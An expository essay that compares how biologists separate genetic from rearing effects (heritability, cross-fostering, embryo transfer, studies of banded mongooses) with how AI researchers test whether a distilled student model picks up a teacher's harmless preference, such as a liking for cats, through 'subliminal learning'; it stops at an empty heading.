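# Biological inheritance, social learning, and whether a distilled AI model takes on its teacher's dispositions

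## Biological inheritance, social learning and model distillation

Children and the young of many other animals resemble their parents, partly because of their genes and partly because of what they pick up after birth. Biologists have spent well over a century trying to tell the two influences apart, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Developers often use distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A trait here is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as naming one animal as a favourite. The student can come to share a trait of its teacher even when the training data do not appear to mention it. Researchers then have to work out whether the student acquired the trait from the data or whether the transfer depended on something the two models had in common from the start.

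### Why resemblance does not reveal its cause

In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who drew the distinction between nature and nurture, found that parents and children were strongly alike in social status, and inferred that heredity was the most likely reason. But parents also pass on wealth, a place to live, knowledge, religion and culture, as Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*. Any of these could produce the same likeness, so Galton's inference does not follow.

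Benning and colleagues challenge a recent analysis of English family records that credited genes with the persistence of social status over four centuries. They reexamined its data and found that, among people born between 1780 and 1859, the more alike a pair of relatives tended to be in their fathers' wealth, the more alike they tended to be in occupational status, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Genes may still have played a part, because closer relatives are more alike in their genes as well as in their fathers' wealth, and the records offer no way to separate the two.

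Quantitative geneticists write an individual's trait value as P = G + E, the sum of a genetic and an environmental part. They can estimate the genetic part from correlations between relatives only if nothing in E passes systematically from one relative to another. Experimenters can meet this condition by assigning genotypes to environments at random. Human families do not meet it, so the same calculation instead gives what Benning and colleagues call total transmissibility, the share of variation due to everything that runs in families, including both genes and money.

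There are at least two distinct channels of transmission. Genetic inheritance is the transmission of DNA from parents to offspring. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, adopt a broad definition of social learning as learning from others rather than through one's own efforts alone. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* also counts learning from other agents' products, so the others need not be present. This matters for AI, where a student model has only its teacher's outputs to learn from. Whiten and Rutz explain that experimenters demonstrate social learning by showing that animals exposed to a demonstrator acquire a novel behaviour more often than a control group without a demonstrator.

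Who the demonstrator is makes a large difference. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman distinguished three pathways: *vertical* transmission from parents to children, *oblique* transmission from unrelated adults such as teachers, and *horizontal* transmission among peers (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*). In vertical transmission, genetic and social influences are hard to separate because the same two people supply the genes and the lessons. In oblique transmission, the adult who teaches a behaviour is not the one who passed on the genes. *Context congruence*, a study of cultural evolution, notes that many researchers group vertical and oblique transmission together as "vertical" because both carry information from experts to novices. This grouping does no harm in studies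 of how long a tradition lasts, but it removes the distinction that could help explain why offspring resemble their parents.

Tamariz and colleagues report that in a survey published by Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues in 1982, students' correlation with their parents was 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics, while their correlation with their friends was only 0.05 to 0.20 across topics. Tamariz and colleagues warn against attributing resemblance to any single cause, because relatives share genes and living conditions as well as parental teaching, and people choose friends who are already like them.

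Genetic and social inheritance are easier to tell apart when the parents and the carers are different individuals. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used this idea in 1973 in one of the first mathematical models of the problem. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) recount in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* that the model treated genetic and vertical cultural transmission as distinct processes and represented oblique transmission by adoptive parents drawn at random. Such cases sometimes occur in nature. In *Decoupling of genetic and cultural inheritance in a wild mammal*, Sheppard, Marshall and colleagues (2018) studied banded mongooses, whose young grow up with specific adult carers other than their parents. Biologists can also create such cases by moving young to unrelated carers, which is called cross-fostering.

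### What heritability measures

Heritability is a number that often comes up in discussions of inheritance, and readers often misunderstand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. One student in a class is 6 feet 2 inches tall and another is 4 feet 2. Both are cloned, and each clone is raised in the other student's environment. If each clone grows to the height of its original, the difference between the students came from their genes, but if each grows to the other student's height, it came from their environments. Most likely, the clones' heights would fall somewhere in between, which would mean that both genes and environment contributed.

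Heritability turns this into a fraction:

heritability = Var(G) / Var(P)

Here Var(P) is the variance of the trait in a population (the average squared distance from the mean), and Var(G) is the part of that variance due to genetic differences. A narrower version counts only genetic effects that add up independently of one another. The fraction runs from 0 to 1. It describes differences among members of a population, so two common readings of it are wrong.

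Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences, not a measure of how far genes are involved in building the trait. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence*, gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes direct the growth of the hand, yet much of the *variation* in finger number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. The fraction also doesn't apply to individuals. *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains that a heritability of 80% for height does not mean that genes supplied 80% of a person's height and diet the rest.

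Heritability also doesn't measure how fixed a trait is, as height again shows. Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts*, pooled 143,390 pairs of twins born between 1886 and 1994. Their heritability estimates for European men were between 0.69 and 0.87 in every birth cohort. Yet the average height of European men in the sample rose from 171.5 cm for those born up to 1909 to 180.7 cm for those born in the 1970s, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. Better living conditions can make everyone taller while genes still account for most of the differences between people.

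Even as a description of variation, a heritability estimate can mislead when parents pass on culture as well as genes. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, report that standard heritability estimates for IQ range from 0.5 to 0.8, and that models that include parent-to-child cultural transmission lower them to between 0.29 and 0.42. The exact figure depends on how one models the culture.

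Genes and environment can also interact, meaning that the effect of an environment differs from one genotype to another. Suppose a rich diet made one strain of mouse bold and left another unchanged. There would then be no general answer to how much of the boldness is due to diet and how much to strain, because the result would depend on which strains and diets were in the sample.

### Base models, fine-tuning and distillation

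A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or often a single digit. The model writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts.

A network's training starts from random weights, called its initialisation. Pretraining then adjusts the weights over a vast body of text so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, from which developers make other models. In many distillation experiments, the shared starting point is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has already had some training in following instructions.

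*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) denies that a network with random weights is a blank slate, noting that researchers think the random values themselves make some things easier for a given network to learn than others. In any case, two networks with the same design and different initialisations end up with different weights, even after training on identical text.

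Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers may let it alter every weight (full fine-tuning), or they may use a cheaper method, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

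W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B is a tall, thin table with only r columns and A a short, wide one with only r rows. The number r is the adapter's *rank*, and α is a setting that scales the update. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A low rank saves computing time, and it also restricts the kinds of change that the student can undergo.

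Distillation trains one model, the student, on examples from another, the teacher. It has two main forms. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, including tokens the teacher did not write. For example, if a teacher writing a list of numbers gives 60% probability to the digit 4 and 30% to the digit 7, then writes 4, a hard-label student receives only the 4, while a soft-label student also receives the probabilities.

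In symbols, let t(v) and s(v) be the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and let y be the token that the teacher wrote. Training makes one of these quantities as small as possible:

- hard label: −log s(y)
- soft label: −Σ t(v) log s(v), summed over all tokens v

If the teacher draws y according to its own probabilities, the first quantity equals the second on average. Hard labels are thus a noisy version of soft ones, and a developer can make up for some of the noise with more data. For one complex trait, *Beyond Owls* (2026) used 90,000 number sequences when the student trained on the teacher's scores for its 32 most likely tokens, and 4.5 million when the student trained on sampled text. It also built the two teachers differently, so the fifty-fold difference does not measure the benefit of soft labels. Anyone who can see only a model's answers has to use hard labels.

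### The subliminal learning procedure

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that show no visible connection with it. They named the effect subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues follow their procedure closely, and in its basic form it goes like this:

1. Researchers take a base model and give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt tells the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The model with this prompt is the teacher.
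2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, for instance to continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that has the wrong format or contains anything except numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the surviving requests and answers. This copy is the student. It never receives the prompt about cats.
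5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and sampling 100 answers to each, and count how often the word "cat" turns up.

This is hard-label distillation, and in the open-weight experiments of Cloud and colleagues the student was a rank-8 adapter. The teacher has the same weights as the base model, and its preference for cats comes entirely from the instruction. If the student acquires the trait, it does so through a change in its weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers.

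A student that answers "cat" may not have learned that from the numbers, since the base model might already have said "cat" quite often. The definition in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore requires that the probability of the teacher's trait *increase* after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on number lists could in principle shift a model's favourite animal whoever wrote the lists, so a stricter comparison uses a matched control, a student with the same training on data from a teacher without the trait. This control serves the same purpose as the animals without a demonstrator in a social learning experiment.

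The final question is also a cruder measure than it seems. Because scoring counts a single word, a student that answers "wolverine" gets no credit for "wolf", and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to grade such replies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. When the teacher favours owls and the student then names owls, the student may have acquired the preference, or only the concept of an owl, which now comes up more readily whatever the question. Asking for a favourite cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

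### A provisional comparison

The biological and AI problems have the same structure if one treats the base model as a student's origin and the training data as its rearing. An origin effect is a difference between students that comes from their base models, and a rearing effect is one that comes from their training data. An interaction is an effect that depends on the combination of the two, for example if certain data changed students from one base model but not students from others.

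In the basic procedure, teacher and student come from the same base model, so origin and rearing go together, as they do for a child raised by its biological parents. The matched control shows whether the data affected this kind of student, but not whether the same data would have the same effect on a student of different origin. However, developers can make as many exact copies of a base model as they like and train each on different data, which is very nearly the clone experiment that nobody can carry out on people.

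The comparison between a base model and a genome is a working assumption. A genome is the product of evolution over many generations, whereas a standard network, as Kotar and Tuckute (2025) observe in *Model Connectomes*, goes through a single large training run without inherited constraints. A base model's weights also depend heavily on its pretraining text, so this "origin" is itself learned, and one could reasonably object that it resembles an early upbringing more than a set of genes. Experiments that vary the base model and the training data separately will test the comparison.

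## How cross-fostering separates birth from upbringing

In the simplest cross-fostering experiment, researchers swap some of the young between two families, A and B. This gives four groups, each labeled with the birth family first and the rearing family second. AA and BB are raised by their own parents, AB are born to A and raised by B, and BA are born to B and raised by A.

If AA turn out bolder than BB, the cause could be birth, rearing or both, since the two groups differ in both. Comparisons with the moved young help separate these causes. AA and AB have the same parents but different carers, so a gap between them points to the carers. AA and BA have the same carers but different parents, so a gap between them points to something the young brought with them.

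### Two worked examples

Suppose a researcher scores the young for boldness and gets these (invented) averages:

| | Rearing family A | Rearing family B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth family A | AA: 10 | AB: 7 | 8.5 |
| Birth family B | BA: 6 | BB: 3 | 4.5 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | |

Three sums summarise the table:

- origin effect = (AA + AB)/2 − (BA + BB)/2 = 8.5 − 4.5 = 4
- rearing effect = (AA + BA)/2 − (AB + BB)/2 = 8 − 5 = 3
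- interaction = (AA − AB) − (BA − BB) = 3 − 3 = 0

Growing up with A rather than B adds three points for both A's young and B's young, so the carers have the same effect whoever the parents were. The seven-point gap between AA and BB, which is observable without cross-fostering, splits cleanly into four points from birth and three from upbringing.

Now suppose the averages are these instead:

| | Rearing family A | Rearing family B | Average |
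|---|---|---|---|
| Birth family A | AA: 10 | AB: 3 | 6.5 |
| Birth family B | BA: 3 | BB: 10 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | |

The origin and rearing effects are both 6.5 − 6.5 = 0, but every score depends on whether origin and rearing match, and the interaction is 7 − (−7) = 14. A researcher who reported only the first two numbers would wrongly conclude that neither birth nor upbringing matters. Comparing undisturbed families would not reveal the mistake, because AA and BB score the same. Real interactions are usually less extreme, though researchers have found that what some songbirds learn depends on the combination of their genes and their tutor.

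*Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* (Koehl, 2015) describes a milder case. The psychologist Robert Tryon had bred one line of rats that made few errors in mazes and another that made many. Cooper and Zubek later found that the size of this inherited difference depended on the cages in which the rats were raised. Bare cages made the good learners much worse and left the poor learners as they were, while cages full of ramps, swings and tunnels brought the poor learners up to the level of the good ones.

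Moving could also explain the results in the second table, because the groups that scored 10 stayed at home and the groups that scored 3 moved. If the move itself does harm, through cold, stress or a hostile reception, it would produce exactly these numbers. With only four groups, the interaction and the effect of moving are both calculated as AA + BB − AB − BA, so statistics cannot separate them. Researchers need extra groups. Danchin, Pujol and Wagner (2013), in *The Double Pedigree*, recommend moving some young to another family of the same kind, and taking others away for a similar time before returning them to their own family. If A's young still score 10 with a different A family, the scores depend on the match between young and family, but if they drop to 3, the move itself is lowering them.

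### Whole litters and half litters

Researchers can exchange entire litters or only part of each. If two mothers trade whole litters, this gives AB and BA, and the researcher has to get AA and BB from other litters that stayed with their mothers. That works well when A and B are laboratory strains, because many families can represent each strain. It works less well in the wild, where each family is unique. All the siblings in a brood go to the same carers, so none remain at home for comparison.

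In a partial swap, two mothers exchange half of their young, so each nest holds young from both births and one pair of litters provides all four groups. Cheverud, Leamy and colleagues (1983) did this with laboratory mice in *Quantitative genetics and the evolution of ontogeny*. They paired mothers that gave birth on the same day, trimmed each litter to eight pups and exchanged a random half. Danchin and colleagues consider it crucial to move only some of the siblings, because comparing siblings raised in different homes separates the two kinds of inheritance.

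*No evidence for sibling or parent–offspring coadaptation in a wild population* (2018) explains that broods from two nests rarely hatch at exactly the same time, so a mixed nest tends to contain older, larger chicks and younger, smaller ones. Chicks in mixed nests are on average smaller and more likely to die than chicks in undisturbed nests, whether or not they were moved. This makes it unfair to compare mixed nests with undisturbed ones, but moved and unmoved chicks within a mixed nest can still be compared fairly because a moved chick is as likely to be the older as the younger.

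Some projects use both methods. *Inheritance of Material Wealth in a Natural Population* (2024) describes a study of wild birds in which researchers exchanged complete clutches of eggs in five of the years between 2002 and 2017, and two to four three-day-old nestlings from 2010 to 2022. They chose nests with similar clutch sizes and the same hatching date to limit differences in size.

### Splitting the variance

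With dozens of families there is no longer a single gap between A and B to explain. Researchers instead ask how much of the variance in a trait follows the birth family and how much follows the carers. The total can be written as

V_P = V_O + V_R + 2Cov(O,R) + V_O×R + V_E

where

- V_P is the total variance of the trait,
- V_O is the variance between birth families (origin),
- V_R is the variance between rearing families,
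- Cov(O,R) is the covariance of origin and rearing, which is positive if families whose young start out with more of the trait also rear young in a way that increases it,
- V_O×R is the variance due to particular combinations of birth and rearing family, and
- V_E is the residual, meaning the differences that remain between young with the same parents and the same carers.

In undisturbed families, the covariance is mixed in with the other sources of variance. Random fostering removes it, because a young animal's carers are chosen without regard to its parents. Researchers can therefore measure the covariance by comparing home-reared and fostered litters. The variance between litters reared at home includes V_O + V_R + 2Cov(O,R), while the variance between litters with randomly chosen foster mothers includes only V_O + V_R. If the interaction contributes equally to both, the difference between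 them is 2Cov(O,R).

McAdam, Boutin and colleagues (2002), in *Maternal effects and the potential for evolution in a natural population*, applied this method to wild red squirrels in the Yukon, exchanging about half the young between the litters of 33 pairs. The rearing mother accounted for 81% of the variance in growth in body mass, and the squirrels' own genes for only 10%. For growth in body size, the figures were 43% and 33%. Neither trait showed any sign of an interaction. For body mass, genes for growing fast tended to occur with genes for being a mother whose young grow fast, with a positive covariance equal to 13% of the total variance. Mothers whose young grew fast had smaller litters and gave birth earlier in the season.

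The share of variance due to upbringing also changes as animals grow up. Cheverud and colleagues measured 432 mice from 108 families about once a week until they were nearly full-grown. The foster or natural mother who nursed a mouse accounted for about half of the variance in most body measurements around weaning, at three weeks, but for only about 15% at 66 days. Heritability averaged 0.29 and showed little trend. An estimate of how much upbringing matters therefore applies only to the age at which the mice were measured.

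### What the origin term contains

V_O contains only part of the genetic variance, along with some variance that is not genetic, so it is not simply "the genetic part".

Additive genetic variance, V_A, is the variance due to genetic effects that simply add up. Each offspring receives a random half of each parent's genes, so its additive value is half the mother's value, plus half the father's, plus a deviation that depends on which halves it received. Full siblings share the two parental contributions but not the deviation. If the parents are unrelated and mate at random, each contribution has a variance of ¼V_A, because halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The variance between families is therefore ¼V_A + ¼V_A = ½V_A. The other half of V_A is variance among full siblings within families, and is part of the residual variance.

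This is why Cheverud and colleagues doubled the variance between birth mothers to estimate V_A. The trouble is that siblings have more in common than additive effects. In full,

V_O = ½V_A + ¼V_D + V_pre

V_D is the dominance variance, which comes from particular pairings of the two gene versions an animal carries at the same place in its DNA. Full siblings have the same pairing a quarter of the time, hence the ¼. V_pre is the variance due to prenatal effects, such as conditions in the womb or the contents of the egg. Siblings have already shared these effects by the time an experimenter can separate them.

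Doubling V_O then gives V_A + ½V_D + 2V_pre, which counts the prenatal variance twice. If a trait has a total variance of 100, of which 30 is additive, 10 is prenatal and none is due to dominance, V_O is 15 + 10 = 25. Doubling it gives 50, so the researcher reports a heritability of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3.

Doubling also assumes that the siblings have the same father. Young with the same mother but different fathers share only a quarter of V_A, so doubling underestimates it. McAdam and colleagues did not know how many fathers each squirrel litter had. They could still infer that average relatedness was at least 0.29, because a lower value would have made part of the residual variance negative, which is impossible. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 and half-siblings 0.25, so the litters could not all have consisted of half-siblings.

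### Conditions that the design relies on

The arithmetic above depends partly on researchers moving the young early, because whatever the parents do before the move counts towards origin. Danchin and colleagues point out that social influences can begin very early in development, and advise moving the young of egg-laying species while they are still in the egg. Most experimenters working with mammals settle for moving them on the day of birth.

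Moving animals to a foster mother at birth does not remove effects the womb has already had. *Intergenerational trauma transmission is associated with brain metabotranscriptome remodeling and mitochondrial dysfunction* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers stressed some pregnant mice and then exchanged pups between stressed and unstressed mothers. Pups of unstressed mothers became less sociable and gave up sooner in a swimming test if a stressed mother reared them, which is a rearing effect. But pups of stressed mothers still had these problems, with slight improvement at most, when an unstressed mother reared them. The researchers had decided which mothers to stress, so there was no reason for the pups' genes to differ, even though the result looks just like inheritance.

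How much this matters depends on the trait and the animal's age. Hadfield, Heap and colleagues (2013), in *Disentangling genetic and prenatal sources of familial resemblance across ontogeny*, complain that geneticists tend to attribute the origin effect to genes and behavioural ecologists to the mother's investment in the egg, largely according to what interests them. In a large experiment on wild blue tits, they separated the two for body mass and found that differences between clutches of eggs mattered for young chicks but soon faded. They take this as a reason to prefer the genetic explanation for many types of trait. That seems fair for body mass in older chicks, but it is less clear for behaviour, because the stressed mice had problems that lasted into adulthood.

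Placement also has to be random, and in the wild it rarely is. Researchers can only swap young between nests with young of about the same age, and these are easier to find when many pairs breed at once. Winney, Nakagawa and colleagues (2015), in *Troubleshooting the potential pitfalls of cross-fostering*, checked twelve years of their own data on house sparrows and found that moved nestlings were more likely to survive in the nest than unmoved ones. This was partly because researchers had not spread the swaps evenly over breeding conditions or picked the nestlings at random.

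Finally, foster parents have to treat foster young as they would treat their own. Cox, So and Rissman (2013) tested this in *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, using two inbred strains of mice, the calmer B6 and the more aggressive DBA. Mice within an inbred strain are genetically almost identical. The researchers expected B6 males to become more aggressive if DBA mothers reared them, and these males did attack an intruder sooner than B6 males that had stayed with their own mothers. But B6 males with *B6* foster mothers also attacked sooner, so fostering itself had made the difference. Without this extra group, the four standard groups would have seemed to confirm the prediction. Fostering had no such effect on DBA males.

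Cox and colleagues then compared nine B6 mothers caring for their own pups with ten caring for other B6 mothers' pups. The foster mothers took longer to fetch the pups back to the nest, licked them less and spent more time away. The groups were small, and other researchers have not always found the same thing. *Intergenerational transmission of maternal behavioral traits in mice* (2024) cites an earlier study of the same strain in which foster mothers licked pups more than natural mothers did. In *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice* (2015), B6 mice raised by a B6 foster mother later cared for young normally, whereas those raised by a less attentive mutant mother nursed and licked less. Whether fostering itself has an effect probably depends on the strain and the behaviour, so each experiment needs a control group of young fostered within the strain.

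### When the young shape their own upbringing

Carers provide an environment for the young, but they also respond to how the young behave, which depends partly on genes. This is a form of gene–environment correlation, meaning that individuals with certain genes tend to end up in certain environments.

Genes and environment can become correlated in two ways that matter here. A *passive* correlation arises because the parents who pass on genes also provide the home. It is one source of the covariance term in the variance equation, and random fostering removes it. An *evocative* correlation arises when an individual's inherited behaviour draws a particular response from others. Fostering cannot remove this, because the young take their behaviour with them to the new home.

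Ashbrook and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic variation in offspring indirectly influences the quality of maternal behaviour*, demonstrated the problem in mice. They used 42 lines from the BXD population, a set of inbred lines that carry different mixtures of B6 and DBA genes. They exchanged whole litters between BXD mothers and B6 mothers within a day of birth. The B6 mothers were genetically uniform, so any consistent differences in their behaviour had to come from the pups.

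On days 6, 10 and 14, the researchers separated each mother from her litter for four hours, then reunited them and recorded their behaviour every 20 seconds for 15 minutes. They measured how much the pups solicited care, by trying to suckle and following the mother, and how much the mother nursed and built the nest. Foster mothers tended to provide more care to litters that solicited more, with correlations of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.55 on the three days.

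The researchers also looked for the genes responsible. A region of the pups' chromosome 7 affected how much nest-building their foster mother did on day 6, and a region of chromosome 5 affected her care on day 14. In both cases, mothers did more for pups with the DBA version. The evidence for each region was modest (p-values of about 0.04 after correction for searching the whole genome), and the regions contained 232 and 40 genes, so nobody yet knows which genes are responsible. Mothers also influenced pups. When BXD mothers raised genetically uniform B6 pups, the pups with more attentive mothers solicited more care.

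Ashbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the womb may have contributed. The BXD pups developed inside BXD mothers, and in an inbred line a mother and her pups carry practically the same genes, so some of what looks like an effect of the pups' genes could be a prenatal effect of their birth mother's genes. Either way, the foster mothers were responding to something the pups had brought with them, which is enough to violate the assumption.

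In the first worked example, suppose A's young beg more, any mother responds with more milk, and well-fed young grow up bold. A's young would then score higher with either set of carers, and the table would show an origin effect. The difference would have begun with birth, but upbringing would still have played a part, since the difference would disappear if carers gave every pup the same amount of milk.

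The same animals could also show a larger origin effect if the researcher swaps whole litters rather than half of each. If a whole litter of A's young goes to one mother, only they benefit from their begging. In a mixed litter, begging by A's young may bring the mother back to the nest, where she feeds B's young as well, and this would shrink the origin effect.

Researchers can guard against this by measuring the care itself. Koehl describes an experiment in which her group gave B6 and DBA pups to foster mothers of unrelated strains. Some of these mothers gave a lot of care and others little, regardless of which pups they had. Every pup had moved, so the effect of moving could not be mistaken for an interaction. The amount of care changed the number and shape of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, only in the DBA mice. This is much better evidence of an interaction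 than the four standard groups can provide.

### Embryo transfer and statistical cross-fostering

The effects of the womb are harder to isolate, but researchers can do it with embryo transfer, placing embryos from one female in the womb of another. They then foster the young again at birth, so that genes, womb and rearing can all vary separately.

Darlene Francis and colleagues cross-fostered B6 mice with the more stress-prone BALB strain, in a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* and described by Emory University at the time. They put B6 embryos in BALB or B6 surrogate mothers, then gave the newborns to BALB or B6 mothers to raise. B6 mice that were both carried and raised by BALB mothers explored less and did worse in mazes, as BALB mice do. According to Koehl, B6 mice that were only carried or only raised by BALB mothers behaved like ordinary B6 mice in most of the tests.

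This result shows that fostering at birth can mislead. Researchers who only moved ordinary B6 newborns to BALB mothers would have found no change and attributed the difference between the strains to origin, which many readers would take to mean genes. Yet the B6 mice in this study became BALB-like with no change in their genes. The finding has limits, since neither environment affected one measure, of how the mice process sensory information. Koehl also notes that nobody had tried the reverse, putting BALB embryos in B6 mothers, so BALB mice might be less flexible.

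Other embryo-transfer experiments have given different answers about the womb's influence. In *Maternal effects on body weight in mice*, Al-Murrani and Roberts exchanged fertilised eggs between mice from lines bred for large and small size. They found that the prenatal mother had no important effect on weight, while the rearing mother had a detectable one. In *Uterine and Postnatal Maternal Effects in Mice*, researchers bred mice for fast or slow growth in the first ten days of life, which changed both the pups and the effects of the mothers' wombs and nursing on body weight. There seems to be no general rule, so researchers need to check for womb effects in each case. Even embryo transfer doesn't remove all of the genetic mother's non-genetic influence, because the embryo begins in her egg, with whatever she put there.

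It is also impractical on a large scale, as Ashbrook and colleagues remark, and not feasible for most wild animals. Where researchers know the family tree of a whole population, they can instead compare more distant relatives, such as cousins, who share some genes but neither a mother nor a nest. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* (2012) combined a family tree with cross-fostering to separate additive genetic variance from everything else that nestlings share through their nest of origin. Cross-fostering still matters when the family tree is known. Danchin and colleagues argue that in undisturbed populations the family tree and the "cultural pedigree", the record of who learned from whom, are almost identical, so a statistical model has too little information to separate their effects. Pick, Walling and Kruuk, in *Simple maternal effect animal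 models may provide biased estimates*, add that the simpler models of this kind may misjudge both the genetic and the maternal variance.

Wolf and Cheverud (2012), in *Detecting Maternal-Effect Loci by Statistical Cross-Fostering*, propose a method that uses DNA data from mothers and offspring, without moving any animals. If a gene has two versions, 1 and 2, an animal can be 11, 12 or 22. The gene may affect the animal that carries it, and a mother's versions may also affect her young through the way she mothers them. These two effects are hard to separate because a mother passes on one of her two copies. An 11 mother cannot have 22 offspring, and a 22 mother cannot have 11 offspring, so two of the nine mother-offspring combinations never occur.

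Let a_o be half the difference that an animal's own genotype makes between 11 and 22, and a_m half the difference that its mother's genotype makes. If neither effect involves dominance, a researcher who compares 11 and 22 offspring in ordinary families will find

apparent own effect = a_o + ½a_m

So a gene that acts only through mothering, with a_o = 0 and a_m = 2, would seem to have an effect of 1 on the animals that carry it.

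Wolf and Cheverud get around this by using only some of the animals. Offspring that are 12 can have mothers of all three types, so comparing these offspring across mothers isolates the mother's effect while keeping the offspring's genotype constant. Mothers that are 12 can also have offspring of all three types. Comparing their young keeps the mother's genotype constant and leaves only the offspring's own effect. With a fuller version of this model, they found six places in the genome of an experimental mouse population where the mother's genes affected her offspring's body size.

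Because the families stay intact, the method can detect the effects of a mother's genes before birth as well as after, although it cannot distinguish the two. It also separates the mother's genes from her offspring's only at the place in the genome under study, and a gene that acts differently depending on which parent it came from can mimic a maternal effect. Most importantly for the study of learned behaviour, it detects only influences that vary with the mother's genes. If one mother teaches her young a habit and a genetically identical mother does not, researchers can detect the difference only by moving the young.

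## Studies of animals and people raised by non-parents

Young banded mongooses normally grow up with adults other than their parents, so biologists can study the influence of carers without moving any animals. These small African carnivores live in mixed-sex groups, where several females usually give birth on the same day and the group raises all the pups as one litter. Vitikainen, Thompson and colleagues (2019) report in *Live long and prosper* that mothers do not favour their own pups, even when suckling. For the first month the pups stay in an underground den, where one or more adults "babysit" them while the others forage. The pups then start to go out with the group, and most pair up with a single adult, called an escort, who feeds, carries and protects them until they can feed themselves at about three months.

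An escort is no more closely related to its pup than a random member of the group would be. But in *A double pedigree reveals genetic but not cultural inheritance of cooperative personalities*, Nichols, Arbuckle and colleagues (2021) put the average relatedness of pups and adults at 0.21, not far below the 0.25 of half-siblings, so a pup may resemble its escort partly because they share genes. A fair test compares this resemblance with the pup's resemblance to other adults in the same group, who are on average just as closely related to it.

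### Foraging niche in mongooses

Sheppard and colleagues made this comparison for foraging niche, meaning where an animal feeds and on what. They inferred each mongoose's niche from its whiskers, which take up carbon and nitrogen from food as they grow. Both elements come in heavier and lighter forms. The proportion of heavy carbon varies with the habitat the food came from, and the proportion of heavy nitrogen varies with the food's place in the food chain. Each mongoose can be plotted as a point using these two proportions, and the distance between two points shows how much the animals' diets differ.

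The researchers had 107 samples from mongooses aged between 29 days and 5.6 years. They paired each with a sample taken within a month of it from the adult that had escorted that animal as a pup. They then replaced every escort with a random adult from the same group, calculated the average distance, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average distance was 0.67 for the real escorts and 0.77 for the random adults. About two in a thousand of the repetitions gave an average at least as small as that for the real escorts (p = 0.002).

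Age matters because a whisker takes about six months to grow back. Whiskers from 11 pups still with their escorts mostly reflected their mothers' diet during pregnancy and the milk they drank, and these pups were no closer to their escorts than to anyone else. The resemblance had appeared by 3 to 12 months of age (0.94 against 1.13, from 32 samples), but some of it may come from food their escorts had given them, since these whiskers grew partly during the escorting period. The adults provide better evidence because they averaged 2.2 years old, so their whiskers no longer held any trace of what their escorts had fed them. They were still closer to their escorts than to other adults (0.53 against 0.62, from 64 samples).

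There is also some direct evidence of learning. In an earlier experiment with a food puzzle, two members of the same research project found that pups picked up their escort's technique, such as smashing hard-shelled food or biting it open. This evidence helps because pups in the whisker study were not randomly assigned to escorts. Vitikainen and colleagues describe pups aggressively defending access to an escort while the pairs are forming. If certain kinds of pup tended to end up with certain kinds of adult, the two might have similar diets without either learning from the other.

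The escorts' influence looks real but modest, since 0.67 is only 13% less than 0.77. The evidence that pups do not inherit their niche from their genetic parents is weaker. Offspring were no closer to either parent than to a random adult, but this result rests on 27 comparisons with mothers and 17 with fathers (24 and 19 according to the methods section), involving nine mothers and eight fathers. A sample this small could easily miss a genetic influence as modest as that of the escorts.

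Sheppard and colleagues also tested a prediction from the theory of cultural evolution. Members of a group should become more alike with each generation if each pup learns from several adults and settles on roughly their average, but different habits can persist side by side if each pup learns from one adult. Pups with a single escort resembled that escort (0.63 against 0.75 by chance), and pups with several resembled theirs less (0.72 against 0.80). This fits the theory, but the researchers didn't compare the two sets of pups with each other, and their gaps from chance, 0.12 and 0.08, are not very different.

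They also say that pups copied their escort more faithfully if they spent more time together, but their data offer little support for this. Among pups with one escort, the gap was 0.12 for those who spent more than half of the escorting period with it and 0.11 for those who spent less. Only the first result was statistically significant, but it came from 35 samples, compared with 12 for the second.

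### Helpfulness in mongooses

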